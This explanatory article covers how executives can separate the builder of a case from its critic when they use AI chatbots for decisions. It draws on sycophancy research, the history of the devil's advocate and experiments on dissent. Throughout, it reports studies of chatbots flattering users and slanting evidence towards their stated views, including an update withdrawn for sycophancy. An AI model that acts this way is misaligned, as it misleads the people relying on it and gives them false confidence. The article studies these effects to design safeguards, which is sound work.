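# Separating the Builder of a Case from Its Critic in AI-Supported Decisions

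## Background: builders, critics and AI systems that agree

Separating the builder of a case from its critic means having one party argue for a proposal and another attack it before anyone decides. The builder is the person, team or AI system that assembles the argument and evidence, and the critic looks for what is wrong with them. The decider, who may be one person or a body such as a board, hears both and chooses. Courts and churches have used similar arrangements for centuries. The idea now appears in management advice about AI because many executives prepare decisions with chatbots, which have a documented tendency to agree with their users.

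The industry analyst Kashyap Kompella, in TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, imagines a chief executive who asks a chatbot to build the case for buying a fast-growing company. The executive supplies the evidence and puts the conclusion into the request, so the executive is the builder and the chatbot only drafts. If nobody else reads the draft, any criticism must also come from the executive, who then makes the decision. One person has then filled the roles of builder, critic and decision-maker, although the document looks like outside analysis and its figures make guesses seem more precise than they are.

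In a 2026 Deloitte survey cited by TechTarget, 60% of executives said they regularly use AI to support their decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO’s Bot Debacle* (2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit over a chief executive who consulted ChatGPT on strategy towards a subsidiary. The court read the sessions as evidence that he wanted to fire the subsidiary's key executives and take control for financial reasons, and that he came up with his stated grounds afterwards as a pretext. A law firm's note on what appears to be the same case, Cooley's *Yes, Your CEO’s AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)*, adds that he acted on the chatbot's suggestions in a $250 million dispute over an earnout, the part of a purchase price that depends on how the acquired business performs.

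### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to affirm the user's stated view even when that makes its answer less accurate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measure it by taking prompts in which the user states or implies something false, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 for how strongly it endorses that stance, and averaging the scores. Mistakes that a model would make without any hint of the user's opinion do not count as sycophancy. A chatbot that overvalues the target company because it misread the accounts is therefore not sycophantic, but one that raises its valuation because the executive sounded keen is.

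Business forecasts can rarely be called false when they are made, so this definition is a bit narrow for decisions. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, use a wider one that covers "inappropriate agreement", which includes endorsing a claim that lacks support or glossing over a real dispute. They do not penalise a model for agreeing with a user who is right. This exemption matters for an AI critic because some acquisitions should be approved, and a critic that objects to every one doesn't help the decider identify them.

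Training on human approval can teach an AI system to agree with its users. Developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people choosing tend to prefer answers that match the user's premise, the reward model learns that preference. Shapira and colleagues prove that further training amplifies it whenever answers that endorse a false premise have a higher average score than answers that correct it, using an average that gives extra weight to the highest scores. When OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it blamed having put too much weight on short-term user feedback.

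It is less clear how much of the problem starts with human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three large collections of human choices, and in all three the preferred answer and its rival were most often equally validating. When they differed, the preferred answer was more often the more validating one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this difference came from claims where agreement was warranted. But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, the margin reached 23.4 points for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader had marked as invalid.

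The same researchers found that information about the user can increase agreement even after training is over. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. They tested synthetic users with single questions, so the figure may not apply to a long working relationship. Even so, keeping a profile of an executive probably makes an assistant a worse critic of that executive's decisions.

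### The devil's advocate and groupthink

The best-known appointed critic was the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, officially called the Promoter of the Faith. Before the Church declares someone a saint, it investigates the person's life and the miracles that believers attribute to them. According to *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith* (Gray, 2015), the Church had begun by the 13th century to treat these inquiries as a contest between two parties before an impartial judge. The candidate's patrons built the case for sainthood, and the job of opposing it eventually went to the Promoter of the Faith.

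Reference works disagree about when the office of devil's advocate began, mostly because it grew in stages. Burtsell (1907), in *Advocatus Diaboli*, finds the first formal mention under Pope Leo X (1513–21). Gray dates the first permanent promoter to 1631. Fanning (1911), in *Promotor Fidei*, dates the office to 1708. That year, Clement XI separated it from another legal post, fiscal advocate (Molinari, *Devil's Advocate*).

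The promoter had to write down every possible argument against the candidate, including slight ones. He suggested natural explanations for miracles and selfish motives for good deeds. Fanning writes that the patrons had to answer these objections satisfactorily before the case could proceed, and Burtsell writes that no important act in the process was valid in the promoter's absence. Only the pope could reject a candidate, but the promoter could hold up a case as long as his objections went unanswered. Molinari reports that the patrons of several promising candidates had to give up for this reason. In the cases that succeeded, the objections had forced a more thorough study of the person.

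John Paul II (1983), in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, reorganized this process. An official called a relator now prepares the file on the candidate with an outside collaborator. The promoter chairs and votes with the theologians who examine the file. He attends the later meeting of cardinals and bishops as an expert without a vote, and the pope alone decides.

Gray observes that the law no longer explicitly requires the promoter to oppose the candidate. Alberto Royo Mejía, who held the office in 2024, thinks less has changed. In Catholic World Report's *Meet the modern-day ‘devil’s advocate’ in the process of canonization* (2024), he describes his job as preparing all possible arguments against the candidate and says the idea is the same. Both may be right, since Royo is describing practice and Gray the text of the law. But a critic whose duty to object depends on custom is in a weaker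 position than one who can point to a rule. Royo also gives a practical reason for the reform, which is that cases got stuck in "a very tight funnel" when a single promoter studied all of them.

The Yale psychologist Irving Janis later included the devil's advocate in a widely read list of advice for committees. In the early 1970s he described groupthink. The Psychologist summarises it as a strong drive for agreement in close-knit groups, which suppresses critical inquiry and leads to bad decisions. His examples included the American failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the failed landing of anti-Castro rebels at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

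Much of his advice concerned the leader, who should not state a preference when assigning a task and should stay away from many of the meetings. He also recommended having several groups work on the same problem independently, bringing in outside experts to question the members, and asking a different member to play devil's advocate at each meeting. If an organisation adopts only the devil's advocate, the leader can still announce the answer at the start.

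Janis cautioned that his remedies were hypothetical, according to Yale Alumni Magazine. An EBSCO research overview cites Turner and Pratkanis's 1998 conclusion that no study had supported his original model of groupthink. The management scholars Aldag and Fuller complained that articles kept warning of groupthink and proposing cures while the 1971 conception stayed unchanged. A devil's advocate may still be useful, but the evidence for one has to come from direct tests of the role rather than from famous fiascos.

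### Forms of organised opposition

Organisations use several arrangements that people tend to treat as the same. In the acquisition example, each would present the chief executive with a different obstacle.

| Form | Who opposes | What they must produce | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | A person with the assigned job of arguing against the proposal | Objections, with no duty to offer an alternative | Usually not; the Promoter of the Faith could stall a case until the patrons answered |
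| Dialectical inquiry | A second team | A complete rival plan, argued from the same data | No; the decider picks a plan or combines the two |
| Red team | A group that attacks a plan or system on behalf of its owner | An attack, real or simulated, and a report on what worked | Seldom; the owner decides what to do with the report |
| Independent review | Specialists from outside the team that built the case | A written judgement on whether the case holds up | Only where a rule makes their approval a condition |
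| Separation of duties | Nobody has to oppose; a second employee must act | An approval or a matching record | Yes; the transaction cannot go through without it |

Dialectical inquiry takes the most work. A devil's advocate can refute the case for the acquisition without offering another plan, whereas the second team in a dialectical inquiry uses the same accounts to write a full alternative, such as a plan to develop the product in-house. The aim is to expose assumptions that a single plan hides. Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff, who drew on the philosopher C. West Churchman, developed a four-stage version in which participants specify the assumptions behind each position, argue over them, work out which ones they can reconcile, and write a composite strategy.

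Red teams got their name from American war games of the 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Today the term mostly refers to people who try to break into an organisation's computers or buildings with its permission, though some red teams look for flaws in plans and forecasts instead. Unlike a devil's advocate, a red team tries to make a failure happen, at least in simulation, and a successful break-in is harder to dismiss than an argument. The managers who employ a red team commonly restrict its targets and methods, so it may not examine weaknesses outside those limits.

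Reviewers need not want the case to fail, and they may well conclude that it is sound. Their power varies more than that of any other critic in the table, because "independent review" can mean an approval required before anything proceeds or a memo that arrives after the decision.

Unlike the other practices, separation of duties guards against fraud but does little against error. In an accounts department, for example, the clerk who enters an invoice may not also release the payment, so a thief would need an accomplice. But two honest employees who believe the same inflated forecast will both approve a decision based on it, even when the control works as intended. A company can therefore separate duties properly when making an acquisition and still have nobody who criticizes the case for it.

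### Assigned dissent and independence

Assigned dissent is opposition that someone argues because a role requires it. Authentic dissent comes from a person who holds the opposing view, such as a finance director who thinks the price is too high and would say so without being asked. The Promoter of the Faith's dissent was purely assigned. He had to raise weak objections along with strong ones, so the cardinals could not infer his opinion of the candidate from the mere fact that he objected. When the finance director objects, colleagues learn that someone who knows the accounts remains unconvinced, which is itself evidence. Assigning the role, however, guarantees that somebody will speak up even when everyone with real doubts would rather keep them private. A chatbot instructed to attack a plan offers assigned dissent, however good its arguments are.

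A separate role does not by itself make a critic independent. Suppose the strategy director writes the case for an acquisition, the head of risk writes the objections, and both report to a chief executive who wants the deal. Both depend on the chief executive for their pay and prospects, and the head of risk knows that the objections will be unwelcome.

The Vatican's current procedure contains a milder version of the problem. Because the candidate's side proposes the outside collaborator, Gray considered whether the collaborator and the relator might act as opposing parties. He found instead that the rules place the collaborator under the relator's direction and require both to sign a single text.

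The older office came closer to independence, at least from the builders. Benedict XIV, who had been promoter for twenty years before he became pope, made the post autonomous and ruled that its holder could not also be fiscal advocate, according to Molinari. But the pope both chose the promoter, as Urban VIII did in 1631 and Clement XI in 1708, and decided the case. The promoter could stop a weak case that enthusiastic patrons were pushing, but was presumably less useful against a pope who had already made up his mind.

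## An executive tests an acquisition with AI: the prescription and its rationale

Companies that use AI for decisions often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who approves whatever the system produces. Kompella argues in TechTarget that this is an inadequate safeguard when that person is also the builder, like the chief executive in the acquisition example. He proposes five controls, which would work roughly like this for the acquisition:

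- The executive records her initial views before she opens the chatbot and labels them as hypotheses. She might write that the target's growth will last another three years, but she doesn't give this to the chatbot as a fact to build on.
- She asks instead of asserting. "This is the right company to buy" becomes "Should we buy this company, license its product or develop our own, and what evidence would decide it?"
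- Someone builds the opposing case in a clean session, with another person writing the prompt or another model answering it, so that assumptions from the first conversation do not carry over.
- She names an executive or adviser to challenge the premise of the deal. That person needs access to the evidence and enough standing to disagree without suffering for it.
- The company measures how often its assistant disagrees, as well as how useful people find it. A tester can feed it false premises or state a strong preference and check whether its answer holds.

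Kompella also suggests two quick tests. In one, the executive asks for the strongest case for the opposite conclusion and checks whether a small change in growth, customer retention or timing would reverse the recommendation. In the other, she presents the same facts in neutral, favourable and unfavourable wording to see whether the wording changes the conclusion.

Under these controls the executive still makes the decision, and she still helps build the case by writing the first prompt. The clean session and the adviser serve as critics, but neither can stop the purchase. Kompella wants the adviser to be able to disagree without penalty. This protects the adviser but doesn't oblige the executive to answer the objection, whereas the patrons of a candidate for sainthood had to answer objections.

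### Questions instead of assertions

The advice to ask questions rests on an experiment at the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) started with 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model turned each question into ten assertions that affirmed or denied its claim. Some were flat statements, and others began with "I believe", "I am convinced", "The user believes" or "The user is convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts ten times each, and two AI graders scored every answer from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and related faults.

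Questions drew almost no sycophancy, scoring 24 percentage points lower than assertions. Among assertions, convictions drew the most sycophancy, followed by beliefs and then flat statements. An executive who is certain about a deal is therefore likely to get a more slanted answer than one who has doubts, even if both send the chatbot the same accounts.

The researchers also compared ways of correcting for this. Telling the chatbot to answer "without being sycophantic" lowered sycophancy by about 0.6 on the scale of their statistical model, and telling it to rewrite the assertion as a question before answering lowered it by about 1.0. The largest reduction, about 1.7, came when a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question. This also gives some support for the clean session, because a model can't lean towards an opinion it hasn't seen.

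The experiment covered single messages about hobbies, relationships and health, so applying its findings to business is a guess. The scores were also low, with a median of 1 and a maximum of 11. Dubois and colleagues did not test anything like an executive who asks a neutral question and then spends half an hour defending the deal to the chatbot. A neutral question also doesn't change the evidence, which in this example still comes from her.

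### The argument for a separate critic

The remaining controls depend on a broader argument for giving criticism to someone other than the builder. It has four premises:

1. A chatbot told to build a case will produce one whether or not the plan is good.
2. The author of a case is badly placed to see its gaps.
3. A separate critic searches where the builder did not.
4. The decider can weigh what the two of them produce.

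All four are plausible, but there are reasonable objections to each.

### A persuasive case for almost any plan

Suppose the executive initially gives the acquisition a 50% chance of being a good plan, and a chatbot can write a persuasive case for 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Given 100 good plans and 100 bad ones, the chatbot would write persuasive cases for 95 of the good ones and 90 of the bad ones. Good plans make up 51% of those 185, so reading the case should raise the executive's confidence from 50% to only 51%.

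This applies Bayes' theorem. The reader divides the chance of seeing such a case if the plan is good by the chance of seeing it if the plan is bad, then multiplies the prior odds that the plan is good by that ratio. Here the ratio is 95 to 90, or about 1.06. The quality of the prose doesn't affect the calculation. But if the executive wrongly believes that only 30% of bad plans could support a case this good, the same document raises her estimate that the plan is good to 76%.

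In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue that even a perfectly rational reader can make this mistake. They model a user who forms a hypothesis, h*, and shares it with a chatbot to get more evidence. An unbiased chatbot would draw its evidence, d, from the real world, and the user would approach the truth over many rounds. A sycophantic one draws from p(d | h*), the distribution of evidence expected if h* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates as usual, with p(h | d) proportional to p(d | h) × p(h).

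If users start with hypotheses in proportion to their probabilities, p(h), then the average of their updated beliefs is still exactly p(h). The population has learned nothing, even though each user becomes more and more certain of the hypothesis she started with. In the acquisition example, enthusiasts and sceptics could both consult the chatbot for a week and come away no better informed about the target but much surer of their views.

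Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, using a puzzle adapted from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another example from GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples, all of which were supposed to fit the true rule.

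| Examples the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Chosen by the chatbot without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Drawn from a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

Participants with the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Participants who saw random examples found the rule five times as often, and their confidence fell sharply because the examples kept contradicting their guesses. The confidence comparison is somewhat less reliable because 16% of the random group left without giving a final rating, against 2% of the group that received only confirmation. The puzzle was also abstract and paid $1.10, so the results are better evidence of the mechanism than of how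 large the effect would be in a boardroom.

One objection to the first premise is that an executive can check a persuasive case as well as notice that it exists. A case for a bad acquisition may cite retention figures that the accounts don't support. If checking exposes enough of these cases that only 50% of bad plans still have a persuasive one, while good plans stay at 95%, a plan whose case survives has a 66% chance of being good. The builder's document can therefore be informative, but somebody has to check it, and the person who ordered it may not want to.

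### What the author of a case misses

In Wason's original version of the puzzle, the rule was even broader: any three increasing numbers. Participants typically guessed something narrower, such as increasing even numbers, and tested it with triples like 8-10-12. These also fit the true rule, so every test appeared to confirm the wrong guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right on their first attempt, and that those who tried more triples that contradicted their own guess tended to find the rule sooner and more often.

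Psychologists call this habit a positive test strategy. An executive who thinks the target is growing because customers love its product will look at satisfied customers and expanding accounts, but she would find plenty of both even if the real cause were heavy discounting. To tell the two explanations apart, she would have to look at customers who left when their discount ended, and her theory gives her no particular reason to do that. Batista and Griffiths cite research that found a similar pattern in internet searches, where people look up "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and don't recognise that the query is biased.

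However, positive testing is often sensible. Batista and Griffiths note that it is close to the best way to gather information when the target is rare. An executive who screens hundreds of companies for the few worth buying should start with those that look promising. The strategy fails when the hypothesis is narrower than the truth, and she can't tell from her own perspective whether hers is.

Wason's participants could also correct themselves, and 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule. This suggests that authors can find faults in their own work if they learn that they were wrong. But the executive may not learn that she was wrong until after she has paid for the company.

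Another problem with the second premise is that the builder usually knows the plan best. The strategy director who spent three months on the accounts may know which assumption is weakest and have left it out of the paper. In that case the director knows about the gap but has no incentive to mention it, and an outside critic could take weeks to find what the director might have revealed in a minute if asked directly.

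### Where a separate critic looks

Now suppose a separate critic examines the plan, and this critic reports a fatal flaw in 70% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. The table compares the critic's report with the builder's case, again using illustrative numbers and a starting point of 50%.

| What the executive reads | Out of 100 good plans | Out of 100 bad plans | Chance that the plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|
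| A persuasive case from the AI builder | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| A clean report from the critic | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| A fatal flaw reported by the critic | 20 | 70 | 22% |

This critic is fairly mediocre, missing three in ten bad plans and rejecting one in five good ones. It is still far more informative than the builder because its answer depends much more on whether the plan is good.

The same arithmetic shows that separating the critic from the builder isn't enough. If a critic reports a fatal flaw in 95% of bad plans and 90% of good ones, a reported flaw lowers the executive's confidence only from 50% to 49%, which makes this critic as useless as the builder. I think this is a problem for Kompella's advice to build the opposing case in a clean session, since a chatbot that can argue for almost any acquisition can presumably argue against almost any as well. The opposing case may contain useful,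 specific objections that the executive can check, but its existence alone is very weak evidence about the plan. It would be better to ask the second session whether the plan has a fatal flaw, and to leave it free to answer no.

A critic may also share the builder's blind spots. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models extrapolate trends in share prices too far, although the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse. The forecasts were too optimistic overall, their confidence intervals were too narrow, and the extrapolation was difficult to eliminate. The study covered short-term stock returns, not company revenues, but if a chatbot treats revenues similarly, a clean session will remove the influence of the executive's enthusiasm for a fast-growing target but not the model's own bias. Suppose that because of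 this bias the critic catches only 30% of bad plans while still condemning 20% of good ones. A plan that receives a clean report then has a 53% chance of being good, instead of 73%.

AI critics can also search too narrowly. In the 1,200 rule-guessing games of *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), AI players that mostly tested examples fitting their own guess were much less likely to find the rule. An AI critic that decides early that the price is the problem might keep collecting evidence about the price and never look at the target's pending lawsuits.

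Batista and Griffiths's results also complicate the case for a separate critic. The closest thing to one in their experiment was a chatbot that contradicted the participant's guess. Of its users, 14.1% found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those who received confirmation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The contradicting chatbot did outperform the ordinary one, but that difference was barely significant (p = 0.043 on a one-sided test), and participants given random examples found the rule about twice as often as those it contradicted.

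A possible explanation is that a critic who attacks the builder's hypothesis still chooses what to examine based on it. A participant who guesses "increases by 2" and is shown 2-8-14 can switch to "increasing even numbers", which is also wrong. A random list isn't based on the participant's guess and may contradict several assumptions at once. The equivalent for the acquisition would be reading twenty customer contracts chosen at random, regardless of what the builder and the critic are arguing about. Kompella's controls don't include such a check, which could easily be more useful than a second opinion.

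### Weighing the two

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides both the main evidence that deciders can weigh conflicting considerations and the main evidence against worrying too much about sycophancy. In the study, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a pool of 30, which included dividing money between savings and a stock fund, forecasting a company's earnings and playing a prisoner's dilemma. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then decided at once, and in others they talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

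The chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their leanings. Participants who had leaned in opposite directions made final choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chatbot, closing about a fifth of the gap between them. In tasks with a correct answer, errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

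If an ordinary chatbot already does this, a separate critic has less to add than Kompella's article suggests, though he does mention the study as a caveat. Participants seem to have taken in the opposing points even though these were a minority and the tone was agreeable. The share of supporting arguments also predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did. *AI Sycophancy: When It's Good, and When It's Not* (LaMontagne, 2026), an account of ongoing research at MIT, similarly distinguishes numerical sycophancy, where the model shifts its answer towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is a matter of tone. For the acquisition, a chatbot that calls the deal visionary but keeps its valuation the same is probably less harmful than one that soberly raises its valuation by 10%.

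But the participants had not asked the chatbot to build a case for them. Conlon and Schwardmann tested something closer to that with a second chatbot, which had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. The share of considerations supporting their leaning rose to 77%, and the benefit disappeared. On average, choices ended up about where they would have been with no chatbot, roughly as expected from the 51% figure. People became more certain of their decisions than with the ordinary chatbot, and their accuracy improved less, although the difference in accuracy was not always statistically significant.

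An ordinary chatbot improved accuracy here but did badly in the number puzzle, partly because the two experiments made different comparisons. Batista and Griffiths had no group that worked without AI, so their ordinary chatbot looks bad next to random examples. I suspect the other reason is that the chatbot had more to contribute here. It can explain a tax schedule to someone who has never seen one, whereas in the puzzle it could only choose examples. An acquisition resembles both tasks. The chatbot can explain many of the reasons acquisitions fail in general, including some the executive may have overlooked, but it depends on her for facts about this target.

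Conlon and Schwardmann also cite a long line of research on people who interpret new information in ways that favour what they already believe, or who give more credence to good news than to bad. Their own participants mostly had a few dollars at stake and no reputation to protect. They allow that sycophancy could do more damage when a decision involves someone's identity or ego, as a chief executive's favourite acquisition probably does. Role-played opposition may even leave her more attached to the deal, and if the critic is a chatbot, she can ask it again if she dislikes its answer.

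She can also dismiss a human critic without ignoring the report. Suppose the adviser reports a fatal flaw, which on the earlier numbers should lower her confidence that the plan is good from 50% to 22%. If she decides that this adviser objects to everything and would have found a fatal flaw in 60% of good plans too, the same report lowers her confidence only to 46%. She might be right about the adviser. A record of which earlier deals the adviser opposed, and how they turned out, would help her judge whether she is, but few executives will have seen enough acquisitions to have a long record.

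## Experiments with human critics: assigned and authentic dissent

Researchers have studied the effects of appointing a critic, such as an adviser whom an executive names to challenge her acquisition, for more than fifty years. Management scholars mostly compared groups with a formal critic to groups without one, and found that the critic usually improved the plan. Psychologists compared people who played the critic with people who seemed to mean their criticism, and found that the role-players had much less effect.

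### Dialectical inquiry in the field and the laboratory

The management research began with *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (Mason, 1969), a study of planning at RMK Abrasives. *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes two groups of top executives there with almost opposite views of how to run the firm, and a deadline that left no time to test the assumptions behind either view. Mason presented both a plan and a counterplan himself, and showed that every item of ordinary operating data, such as profit and return on investment, could support either one. The executives' dispute was over the assumptions they used to interpret the figures, though they had thought it was over the figures themselves. After watching the debate, they wrote a new plan.

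The opposition in Mason's study was authentic, even though an outsider voiced it, and the people who held the two views also made the decision. Mason didn't compare the company with one that planned in the usual way, so we can't tell from his study whether the new plan was better than what the executives would have agreed on without him.

Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*, criticized the field studies in general because managers reacted well to the method, but nobody had shown that it led to better plans. In the laboratory experiment that Simko describes, Cosier's team had 108 business undergraduates run a small simulated shop for eight rounds, setting prices, product mix, advertising and promotions. After the second round, some students received a plan and a counterplan, some a plan and a critique, some a single expert's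 plan, and some nothing. Students given the critique earned more than those given the counterplan or the expert's plan in all three simulated markets, and more than those given nothing in two of the three.

Supporters of dialectical inquiry objected that this wasn't their method, since the students had read two documents and never held a debate. A 1980 experiment with planners at the United Way of America, a charity, was open to the same objection because each planner worked alone and by post. Judges consistently gave the lowest ratings to plans by planners who had first read a plan and a counterplan, and thought these plans avoided risk too much.

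Mitroff, Mason's collaborator, replied in 1982 that the method was a way for people to learn and to invent new alternatives, and that experiments might be more useful for choosing among existing ones. He had a point, because a counterplan that nobody argues for only gives people more to read. But his reply also makes the method hard to test, because its defenders can say that any group that does badly never really debated.

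### Structured conflict against consensus

In later experiments, people argued with each other. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan gave groups of MBA students a business case. Some groups used dialectical inquiry, some used devil's advocacy, and some tried to reach consensus. Management teachers and researchers rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. According to Simko, both kinds of conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at revealing assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to continue working together and more accepting of their group's decision.

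Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, made the same comparison with fast-rising middle managers. Both conflict methods again led to better decisions than consensus, this time with no difference between the two. Managers who used them reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but accepting the group's decision less, than those in consensus groups. With practice, groups made better decisions in less time and their members reacted more favourably. This was true of all three methods, though, so practice may not have closed the gap in acceptance.

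This could matter a great deal for an acquisition, since the managers who lose the argument may have to spend the next two years integrating the target. A somewhat better plan could produce worse results if they carry it out half-heartedly. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared groups' work with that of their individual members. Groups that used either conflict method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, while consensus groups showed no significant improvement. Structured conflict apparently helped because groups seeking consensus left unused much of what their members could contribute.

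The benefit may be especially valuable when each person knows something the others don't. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) gave each team member a different clue, and the team needed all the clues to identify the best option. Groups with a devil's advocate chose better than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal friction (affective conflict). The researchers recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, also found mixed results in 25 planning groups. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, although the groups took longer. But when members scored low on cognitive complexity, roughly the ability to see an issue in several ways, devil's advocacy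 groups made worse recommendations than the other groups and participated less equally.

The finding that conflict makes people less satisfied has at least one exception. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game instead of a written case. Sixteen groups of four students played the game over a semester, and eight groups of four managers played it for a day. Participants were more satisfied with both conflict methods than with consensus, and many found the debates exhilarating. Groups that used dialectical inquiry also invested more in plant and research, which Chanin and Simko interpret as better long-term positioning. This is weak evidence of better decisions, because a company can overinvest and because only two groups of managers tried each method.

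In his dissertation, Simko also tested a variant called dialectical exchange, in which two subgroups each write a plan and then argue for the other's. Under this method, the acquisition's strongest supporter would have to argue for developing the product in-house, and the supporter of in-house development would have to argue for the purchase. Dialectical exchange performed about as well as dialectical inquiry, and participants perceived less conflict.

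Around 1990 the management scholar Charles Schwenk combined the earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. According to Simko, Schwenk concluded that neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry was better than the other. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise past research as showing that both methods work better than relying on an expert's plan without any conflict. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that cases from real organisations supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy. The cases deserve less weight here because they generally didn't test the two methods side by side.

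### Nemeth's experiments on role-played dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth had doubted for years that an assigned critic could replace one who actually disagreed. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*, she describes two experiments published in 2001 that kept the critic's arguments the same and varied whether the critic had been asked to make them.

In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Nemeth's team had picked a case in which everyone would favour a low award, and all the participants initially chose less than $150,000. The messages they received were preprogrammed. Each participant read that two of the others agreed with her. The remaining person,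 B, either agreed as well or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed this was B's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical either way.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts, separated each participant's own from paraphrases of what she had read, and recorded whether they supported her position or considered both sides. People who faced authentic dissent listed the most thoughts of their own, and their thoughts were balanced between the two sides. People who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held. This is called cognitive bolstering, in which a person responds to a challenge by finding more reasons for her initial view. An executive may likewise leave a staged debate with the same conclusion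 and more arguments for it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it matters what people know about the role-player's own beliefs. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again on screen. The dissenter, an accomplice, typed the same scripted comments in every condition. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could, and the researchers counted the solutions and rated their quality.

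| Did the experimenter ask her to dissent? | What the others knew about her own view | Effect on participants' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No | She believed what she argued | More solutions, and more creative ones |
| Yes | Nothing | No significant difference |
| Yes | She agreed with the majority | No significant difference |
| Yes | She believed what she argued | No significant difference |

The last row is surprising because the critic believed her arguments, everyone knew it, and she used the same words as the authentic dissenter, yet the experimenter's request removed the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they can't hope to change her mind, and that a role-player doesn't show the courage of a real dissenter. If she is right, a chief executive who hears that the finance director has doubts should be careful about making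 the director the official devil's advocate, because the appointment might make the objection easier to ignore.

Nemeth also claims that authentic dissent improves other people's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. If so, even a critic who objects to almost every plan could help by prompting her colleagues to look for evidence and alternatives, as long as they believed she was sincere.

These results are limited because the "authentic" dissenter was also following a script, so the experiments measure the effect of appearing sincere. They don't measure what a finance director who really opposes the deal might add, such as knowledge of the accounts or the motivation to spend a weekend checking them, or what she might lose by speaking up.

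Nemeth sees value in some assigned critiques. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she praises the investment firm Finchwood Capital, whose staff choose a stock and then write a memo against buying it. They spend several days on the memo and have to defend it under questioning. She considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can get. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the effort put into a critique may partly make up for its being assigned.

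### Real disagreement in a group

Other psychologists used dissenters who had formed their own opinions. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, recruited 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. They formed groups of three in which everyone initially preferred the same option, or in which one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. They looked at whether the groups favoured information supporting their preferred option, a group version of the positive test strategy in Wason's puzzle.

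Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than devil's advocacy did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because groups with a dissenting member felt less sure of their choice and so searched more evenly. This supports authentic dissent more strongly than Nemeth's experiments do, because the disagreement was real and the participants were working adults.

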